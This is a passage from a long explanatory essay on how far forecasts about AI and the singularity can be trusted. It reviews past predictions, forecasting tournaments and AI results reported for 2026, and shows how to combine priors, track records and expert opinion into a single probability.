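Karnofsky argues that forecasts about advanced AI are good enough to take seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's casual ones. That supports studying the singularity, but doesn't show that it is likely. He also expects today's forecasters to do better, because they have spent thousands of hours on evidence and practised giving probabilities. Luu replies that this effort doesn't help if the crucial number is a guess. In one model that Karnofsky relies on, the chance of AI powerful enough to transform the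 world is 34% if computing gets no cheaper and 88% if it becomes free. Luu thinks the person who estimated the fall in price lacked the expertise to do so.

### Why most old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from the record of past forecasts how far Open Philanthropy should trust its own, but concluded that he could learn little of value from it. Two of his seven reasons are that the forecasts were vaguely worded and that there was nothing to compare the results with. Another is that the data needed to check a forecast may be missing. For example, someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but neither of the sources the scorers found had figures for exactly that year.

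Forecasters have also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of their predictions right is excellent if they claimed to be 50% sure of each, but poor if they claimed to be 90% sure. Few had much reason to try hard, since there was usually no plan to check the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises ever checked them.

Muehlhauser's last two reasons, which limit what anyone could conclude from a good score, are that few studies are designed to show why one method did better than another, and that past forecasters used different methods from today's forecasters and answered different kinds of question. He found several large reviews. One of them, *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), covers forecasts from the 1990s about 2020. He thought all the reviews had many of these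 problems.

These gaps weaken the pessimists' case as much as the optimists'. Karnofsky mentions two other studies, in which the forecasts were 76% and 37% accurate overall. Nobody can tell which group of forecasters did better without knowing how hard the predictions were.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing precise questions in advance and asking for probabilities. People often cite his early work for the claim that the accuracy of expert forecasts falls towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. In Tetlock's 2005 results, experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and about 16 points for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead.

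A few of Tetlock's questions had a much longer range. In 1988 and 1997 his participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last of them came due in 2022.

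| | New nuclear powers | Secessions and border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists clearly beat the other forecasters. They also beat a rule that assigned every country the true average rate of change, a figure nobody could have known in advance. A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that, given one country that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists would have rated the first as more likely to do so 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. On borders, specialist knowledge made no significant difference, and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

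So some forecasts do hold up over 25 years, but the evidence is limited, as Tetlock and colleagues say. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and most spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. The five nuclear cases involve only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which appeared in both years. The specialists' lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb, but disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had broken out.

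They had also deliberately chosen things that change slowly. Someone who answered "no change" to every 25-year question about nuclear weapons would have been right in 37 of 42 cases. A singularity would be a sudden break with the past, and there is no list of 42 comparable candidates.

### Months are easier than decades

The evidence is far stronger for short-range forecasts, because forecasters can answer hundreds of questions and see the results within months. In Tetlock's later tournaments, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

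AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, although its human scores date from a single round in July 2024.

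Forecasters who are accurate over a few months may not be accurate over decades. Someone predicting how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter can start from a recent figure, and there is little time for anything unusual to happen. Small errors also compound over time. If one forecaster expects computing power to grow by 30% a year and another expects 40%, their predictions for next year differ by about 8%, but after thirty years the second forecaster's prediction is more than nine times the first's.

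Forecasters also get almost no feedback on thirty-year forecasts, and testing AI systems on old questions doesn't solve this problem. The training data of a system trained on today's internet includes what happened between 1990 and 2020, so the system can't make a genuine forecast from 1990. Matching professional forecasters over a few months therefore doesn't show that an AI system can forecast 2060.

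### From a general record to one extreme claim

A futurist's hit rate gives the probability that his next prediction will come true only if that prediction resembles his earlier ones. Suppose well-informed people would have given each of his past predictions a 20% chance, and half of them came true. His support then raised the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 4. If he now makes a claim with a prior probability of 1%, the same ratio raises it to only about 4%, while a prior of 5% would rise to about 17%.

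The calculation also shows that a low hit rate doesn't prove a lack of skill. If outsiders would have given Kurzweil's predictions only a 3% chance on average, a 7% success rate would imply a ratio of about 2.4. Luu's closer look makes this generous reading unlikely, because the predictions that came true were mostly safe ones, such as that no economic collapse would end growth and that cochlear implants would be in widespread use by 2019.

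Using the same ratio for an extreme claim assumes that the futurist judges extreme claims as well as ordinary ones. Asimov got 42% of his easier predictions right and 48% of his difficult ones. Heinlein also got 42% of his easier predictions right, but only one of his 17 difficult ones. Someone who knew only their easier predictions would have trusted both men equally on the difficult ones. The most useful part of a futurist's record for judging an extreme claim is therefore how their earlier extreme claims turned out.

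A forecaster's record is also better evidence about a new claim when that claim depends on the same method as the old ones. Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI and the singularity come from extending exponential curves, as many of his failed predictions did. In 2001 he used this method to predict that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people could live indefinitely. In 2016 he expected this to happen by 2029, which was then thirteen years away.

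Kurzweil's misses are good evidence against trusting dates he derives this way. They matter less for the claim that a singularity will happen eventually, since someone can be right about where technology is heading and wrong about how soon it will get there. They hardly affect the case for an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't rely on his curves.

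## How predictions about machine intelligence have turned out

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would be able to pass for a person in about 30% of short conversations. That did not happen. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a computer program and then say which was which. One program, GPT-4.5, passed as the human 73% of the time. Turing's date was about 25 years too early, but he was right that computers would become able to pass for people. He was also partly right about how it would happen, because he suggested teaching a machine like a child instead of programming in everything it needed to know.

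Sceptics should be scored on the same three points, because scoring dates alone favours them. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction that it would arrive by a certain year has either failed or not yet come due, while nobody who predicted a long wait can have been wrong. Someone who said "never" will have the same perfect record as someone who said "not this decade" until the day it arrives.

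### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines the largest collection of predicted dates for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI somewhat below or above the human level.

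These rules can distort what people meant. In an example from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, one person expects AI "in about 100 years" and another "within about 100 years". The two may well agree, but the midpoint rule places their predictions fifty years apart.

Even so, the disagreement is too large for the rules to explain. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding dates beyond 2100. If the dates followed a bell curve that wide, at least two-thirds of them would be wrong by more than a decade, whatever the correct year.

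About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. That distance is convenient for predictors because it makes their work seem important but leaves little chance that anyone will check the prediction during their careers. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and most of those had also put human-level AI about that far away.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The column showed whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", one of eight kinds of reasoning, not whether the predictor was an expert, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and his co-authors repeats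 the error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the predictors did:

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Experts' predictions differ from outsiders', but that doesn't make them more accurate. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that people who work on AGI may know more, or that the field may attract people who already think success is near. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for outsiders, but these groups had only 13, 16 and six people. Surveys of similar people usually gave dates about a decade later than these public statements, which suggests that people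 who expect earlier dates are more likely to publicize them.

After removing duplicates and doubtful entries and adding some missing ones, AI Impacts had 65 predictions. People who made them before 2000 expected to wait about as long as people who made them later, so the predicted date kept getting later. If the early predictors had been roughly right, the expected wait should have shrunk by a year every year. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, though, so there was little time for a trend to show. All six predictions made before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

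The database is better evidence that forecasters disagree than that they were wrong, because its median predicted date is in the 2030s and many of the predicted dates have not yet passed.

### The hope of living to see it

People might also choose dates early enough for them to benefit. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. According to Rodney Brooks, who worked with her, she compared the year each of them predicted for this with the year he would turn seventy, and the two matched every time, but she did not keep the data.

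Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned Maes's observation, and a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau, into a law. He wrote in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity and found that about half of them did, assuming that everyone lives to 100. This is weak support for the law, because on that assumption a 50-year-old has fifty years left, and a typical forecast of thirty years falls within her lifetime whether or not she hopes the singularity will save her.

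Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people expect AI at about the time they would otherwise die. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (−0.017). If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a 60-year-old about twenty, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

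The law may still hold for technologies that would save a person's life directly. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives mind uploading and the singularity as examples, in contrast to human-level AI. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, and Aaronson mentioned in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil was taking hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances of living that long. Kurzweil's hopes are a reason to check his argument for 2045 more carefully, but they can't show the date is wrong.

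### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In 1955 four scientists proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

The Dartmouth proposal had four authors, and few forecasters have had better credentials. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, and John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were mathematicians who had studied thought and neural networks. The proposal divided the problem into parts and pointed to earlier successes, but it was very wrong. Armstrong and colleagues point out that computers already did complicated calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so there was little reason to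 suspect that understanding an ordinary English sentence would be far harder.

Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field ten years later in his paper *Alchemy and AI*. He saw a repeating pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. His reasons were also good. He thought computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context, and that people recognise objects largely by unconscious processes that nobody knew how to program.

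But Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers might be close to their limit, and that nobody could yet do anything directly towards building an intelligent machine. By 2014 Armstrong and his co-authors could already name digital computers that beat everyone at chess, produced understandable translations and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

Whether Dreyfus or the founders of AI predicted better depends on the period being judged. Dreyfus was the better guide to the twenty years after 1965, because he was right about the difficulties, while the founders underestimated by decades the effort needed to overcome them. But he was wrong to treat the difficulties as permanent, and the founders were right about what computers could eventually do. Anyone who still followed Dreyfus in 2015 would have been badly surprised by the next ten years.

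### Six well-known predictions

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He claimed only that the chance was above 50%, so one miss is weak evidence about his calibration.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. On a strict reading, this prediction failed in 2023. A charitable reader might answer that Vinge predicted only the means, and that the methods behind today's AI existed by then. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) gave the date only as "the fairly near future" and allowed that the singularity might never happen.

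In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second, and that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. In 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do some 80 trillion calculations per second, so his hardware prediction was very nearly right. But no machine at that price has a human-level mind. Armstrong and Sotala had warned about predicting AI from hardware, which works only if building AI requires no new ideas once the hardware exists.

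In a 2024 book, Kurzweil repeated his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. His supposed mechanism is a law of accelerating returns that covers biological evolution as well as technology. Armstrong and his co-authors tested this law by imagining small changes to history. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have stopped Europe from industrialising. If either is plausible, no general law fixed the timing. They found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law. The narrower claim that computing power grows exponentially held up much better under the same test.

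Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil in 2011. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. Their main reason was that human-level software would first require a deep scientific understanding of the mind, and that such understanding gets harder to reach the more scientists learn. It is too early to judge their prediction, but their reason has held up badly. Engineers built today's systems by training large networks on huge amounts of data, without first working out how people think.

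In 2008 Aaronson guessed many centuries or even millennia, "with the obvious potential for black swans along the way", and doubted that a singularity would come before 2045, "or even 2300". He also argued that nobody can say much about how far off a great discovery is until someone has made it. The evidence since then supports this argument better than it supports his guess. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner companion asked him in November 2026 whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis. He warned against being sure of such things anymore, and woke the next morning to the news that AI had proved it.

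| Prediction | Date | Direction | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | missed | right so far | AI now helps to design AI, but no explosion has followed |
| Vinge, 1993: means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | missed if read strictly | right so far | AI has advanced much further than his other routes |
| Moravec, 1998: cheap brain-scale hardware in the 2020s | about right | right | hardware was not enough by itself |
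| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029, singularity by 2045 | open | right so far | good for computing, poor as a general law |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011: singularity still in doubt in 2100 | open | too pessimistic | wrong about needing to understand the mind first |
| Aaronson, 2008: centuries or millennia | open | too pessimistic | right that nobody can see the distance |

A forecast that human-level AI is many centuries away can become less believable long before its date arrives. Suppose one person expects human-level AI around 2500 and would have given AI a 1% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by 2026. Another expects it around 2050 and would have said 10%. An AI proof by 2026 favours the second view by ten to one.

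### The tournament's first results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a fairer test, because both sides gave probabilities for the same precise questions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how well the participants did. Four of the questions concerned AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

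| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further from the outcome on every question. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each row, from about 2 to nearly 4. The four outcomes were not independent, since the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all of them. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3 in the specialists' favour, compared with a combined ratio of about 65 if they had been independent.

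The specialists may also have benefited from being enthusiasts in a field that happened to do well. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the specialists more so. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Companies captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while specialists had expected 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000.

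Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters' poor predictions of AI benchmark results therefore do not by themselves discredit their low estimates of that risk.

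People who expected AI soon have done better over a single year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 volunteers made predictions for 2025 in the open online survey, where the median date for human-level AI was 2030. The AI Futures Project found that their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public interest in AI.

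### Famous problems, ahead of schedule

Armstrong and his co-authors had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a discovery whose timing nobody could predict. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code. They had also confirmed with two separate tools that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and had run it through several independently written checkers.

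The Riemann proof was the second such result in three months. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040, or about 6% a year if spread evenly. The experts were right that it would probably happen, but they expected it to take much longer.

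Other forecasters were also surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier they had expected the proof in 2035. The median date in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was also 2035, but that question covers any Millennium Prize Problem and had only 17 forecasters. It also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result, so Alpöge's proof may not resolve it.

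Yudkowsky thinks the result matters partly because, by his account, people had for decades singled out this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. When AI solved other famous problems, a sceptic could reply that those problems had turned out to suit machines. That reply is much weaker when people picked the problem in advance.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the machine. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof amazing but argues that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months, and Marcus thinks human-level AI would not have needed him. This is a fair objection to claims that AGI has arrived. It applies less well to the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. Most of those came from a single prompt, according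 to a Quanta Magazine report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

These results strongly support the claim that machines can do intellectual work at the highest human level, at least where a computer can check the answer. They make Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, considerably more likely than it looked in 2010. They also count against sceptics who expected the need for new ideas to hold machines back for generations.

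### Faster research and ordinary productivity

Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can test conclusively, including making AI better at making AI. This holds for some AI research, since a computer can quickly measure whether new code runs faster. Testing other ideas requires long and expensive training runs, which no proof checker can replace.

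METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. This is a better measure of how much AI speeds up research than the share of code it writes. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but writing code may not be what limited their research. Progress has also been faster than forecast on METR's tests, which measure the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the best model managed tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

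An intelligence explosion would require each speed-up in research to cause the next, so a single doubling of research speed does not amount to one. If METR's figure rose from two to four and then to eight at shorter and shorter intervals, that would be strong evidence for Good's feedback loop. If it rose only to two and a half and stayed there, the sceptics' case for diminishing returns would look much stronger. One estimate is consistent with either outcome, so the central claim about an intelligence explosion remains untested.

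The economy shows no sign yet of being transformed. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is close to the average since the Second World War. At that rate output per hour would take 33 years to double, whereas total output would double within weeks in the next growth mode Hanson expects. Four months before the report, Altman and Musk had declared that the singularity had arrived. If "singularity" implies an economic transformation, the figure is strong evidence against their claim. It is weaker evidence about the future, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, and Hanson expects the jump only once machines can do most human mental work.

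### Whether people can still follow

In his 2007 talk, Vinge said that events beyond his version of the singularity would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. Aaronson had trouble accepting this even in 2008. He pointed out that every computer above a certain threshold can simulate every other one, though perhaps much more slowly. He thought people might likewise be able to understand a world run by much faster minds, but only by replaying it in extreme slow motion.

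The Riemann proof is a small example of what they disagreed about. Alpöge published no readable version, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one would run to about 60,000 pages. For now, mathematicians know that the theorem is true without knowing why. But they could state the problem themselves and check the answer within a day, and Aaronson expects them to extract the main ideas over the next few years. So far this looks more like Aaronson's slow motion than Vinge's opera. But a proof is an unusually easy case, because Lean can show that it is correct before anyone understands it, and people have no such checker for a machine's economic plan or political advice.

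## Combining opinion, track record and argument in one estimate

The argument itself is the natural starting point for a reader who wants a single probability for the singularity. The reader can use it to set a prior, then raise or lower that estimate based on other people's opinions. Nielsen showed one way to set such a prior in January 2011, when he split Vinge's claim into three steps and multiplied their probabilities.

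### Three steps and their ranges

Nielsen gave a wide set of ranges for reasonable people and a narrower set for moderates.

| Step | Reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within a century | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| A transformed world, given self-improvement | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to just over 70% | about 1% to 50% |

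Nielsen set these limits because he thought nobody knew enough to go beyond them. Someone who was 99% sure of human-level AI would have to rule out unknown obstacles and a collapse of civilisation. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

One reader worried that this reasoning would give a respectable probability to anything people know little about, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen replied that a very low probability is fine when it is based on knowledge. Few spacecraft have gone to Saturn, and their weight limits were so tight that the designers would have noticed a teapot on board, so it is safe to say that no teapot is orbiting Saturn. He knew of no comparable facts that ruled out a singularity.

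Another reader pointed out that the world might change enormously without the second step, self-improvement. Human-level machines that people can copy as easily as software could transform the economy even if they never improved themselves, which is roughly what Hanson expects. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55, which multiply to 14%. If human-level AI without self-improvement would have a 30% chance of transforming the world, that route adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5 percentage points, raising the total to 21%. Nielsen left this route out of his formula because he was estimating Vinge's version of the claim, which includes self-improvement.

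### How many steps to list

Readers of Nielsen's post repeatedly commented on the number of steps. If every uncertain step gets a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, a sceptic can make the overall probability as small as he likes by adding more steps. One reader listed seven main steps, with separate ones for designing the software, building fast enough hardware, running the software on it and leaving it running for long enough.

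To show that finer steps need higher probabilities, Nielsen looked at one stretch of the reader's chain. The low probabilities for each step implied that someone who could design a working AI would still have a 99% chance of never getting it to run properly. Nobody would believe that if asked directly, so the individual probabilities had to be too low. The reader answered that Nielsen's own three ranges were just as arbitrary. The reader had a point, because the check only works if people have some independent sense of how likely the whole stretch is. Someone using this method should therefore estimate the parts and the whole separately, and reconsider if the two disagree.

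Yudkowsky later named this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had done the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would do the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky thought Silver hadn't imagined how much seeing Trump succeed four times would change his mind about him. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome and tend to give everything a middling probability.

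Yudkowsky went too far in advising against the method altogether. He had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) a ridiculous example. Kaufman answered that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that he saw only one likely route. A participant in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments added that the best forecasters there used the method all the time.

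*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) may contain the longest chain of probabilities published on this subject. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that AI would be doing nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. They admit that any such chain is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they allowed for other routes and for the effect of earlier successes on later steps.

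Nielsen's check is useful here too. Five of the ten steps concern regulation, delay prompted by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. They imply a 62% chance that at least one of these would prevent the outcome by 2043, even if engineers had solved every technical problem and built enough factories. The low total still comes mostly from the technical and manufacturing steps. Readers who find 62% too high could set all five of the other steps to 100%, and the total would rise only from 0.4% to about 1%. The biggest single obstacle is cost, with a 16% chance of falling far enough.

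*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains how proponents can make the opposite mistake. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. If each has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, not the 120% that adding them gives. Even 76% is too high if the same obstacle, such as a world war, would block several routes. If all four would succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%.

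### A worked estimate

Suppose someone considers Nielsen's three steps and settles on a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She then looks at the opinions of thousands of informed people. To allow for shared evidence and copying, she treats these as three independent opinions, two in favour and one against.

Track records determine how much each opinion should count. If people like these have been right two times out of three on comparable questions, they would endorse a true claim with probability 2/3 and a false one with probability 1/3. Each of the two opinions in favour then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the one against has a ratio of ½. The combined ratio is 2 × 2 × ½ = 2.

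Finally, she considers that the claim has survived twenty years of discussion. The survival formula gives a ratio of 1.2 if critics refute false claims of this kind at a rate of 0.01 a year, and 7.4 if the rate is 0.1. Her posterior odds are therefore

1/19 × 2 × 1.2 = 2.4/19, which is a probability of 11%, or

1/19 × 2 × 7.4 = 14.8/19, which is a probability of 44%.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The gap between 11% and 44% comes entirely from the rate of refutation, which nobody has measured. The fate of other long-debated ideas suggests that the rate is 0.01 or less, so 11% is the better supported answer. It is also close to the 9.5% she would have reached from the opinions alone.

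Her estimate also depends on the assumed track record. With survival at 1.2, it would be 7% if the people whose opinion she uses had been right 55% of the time, and 36% if they had been right 90% of the time. But no one has a record on comparable questions, because nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion happen or fail to happen. A record of predicting elections or benchmark scores is a poor substitute, so there is little reason to use a ratio far above 2.

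Once she has settled on the lower figure for survival, her prior matters most:

| Prior | Posterior with survival at 1.2 | Posterior with survival at 7.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 13% |
| 5% | 11% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% | 79% |
| 50% | 71% | 94% |

Priors of 1% and 50% are the two ends of Nielsen's moderate range. Two people who start from these priors and accept the same evidence about opinion and survival can end up at 2% and 71%, because they began with different views of the argument.

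### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios assumes that opinions and survival are separate pieces of evidence, but they overlap. Some proponents believe the claim partly because nobody has refuted it. She also counted some critics twice, once for their opinions and once for failing to refute the claim. If the overlap were complete, she should use only the larger ratio, which would lower her estimate from 11% to 9.5% if survival is weak evidence, and from 44% to 28% if it is strong evidence.

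Her prior can also overlap with the opinions. If she reached 5% by reading Chalmers, and both proponents learned the argument from him, she has counted his paper three times.

A marble puzzle in Weatherson's *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) shows how much overlap matters. An urn contains 25 white marbles and 25 black ones. The organiser secretly marks one and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. Ivy sees that seven of the ten are white, so she is 70% sure that the marked one is white. The organiser then swaps the nine unmarked marbles for another nine from the urn and shows the jar to Zack, who also sees seven white. The puzzle is what a third person should believe if he hears only that both of them are 70% sure.

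Averaging gives 70%, but that is too low. Ivy and Zack have seen different marbles, so their evidence adds up, and the answer is

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%.

If Zack had looked at the same ten marbles as Ivy, his report would have added nothing and the answer would have been 70%. When the evidence partly overlaps, Weatherson suggests guessing what share of it is independent and moving that fraction of the way from the answer for fully shared evidence to the answer for fully independent evidence. If half is independent, the answer is about 77%. He compared this shortcut with exact calculations and found the results very close.

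The rule of multiplying independent evidence comes from Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, and it can produce an estimate higher than any of the opinions it combines. Suppose two researchers both started from a 5% prior for a singularity, studied entirely different evidence and each ended at 10%. Each found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Together their evidence has a ratio of about 4.5, so someone who starts from the same prior and hears both opinions should go to 19%. If the researchers had studied the same evidence, she should go only to 10%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that laypeople can sometimes use the same rule to settle disagreements between experts without hearing the evidence behind each opinion. They still need some idea of how much evidence the experts share, which for the singularity is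 probably a lot.

### When the reasons replace the opinion

An opinion is useful to people who haven't heard the reasons for it, because it suggests that good reasons exist. Once they have heard and understood those reasons, the opinion adds little. Yudkowsky made this point in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), using an idea from probability theory called screening off.

His example was a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night leaves it at 90%. Night-time affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowing about the sprinkler makes the hour irrelevant. In the same way, the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments persuade experts.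 For someone who has the arguments,

P(claim given argument and expert belief) = P(claim given argument).

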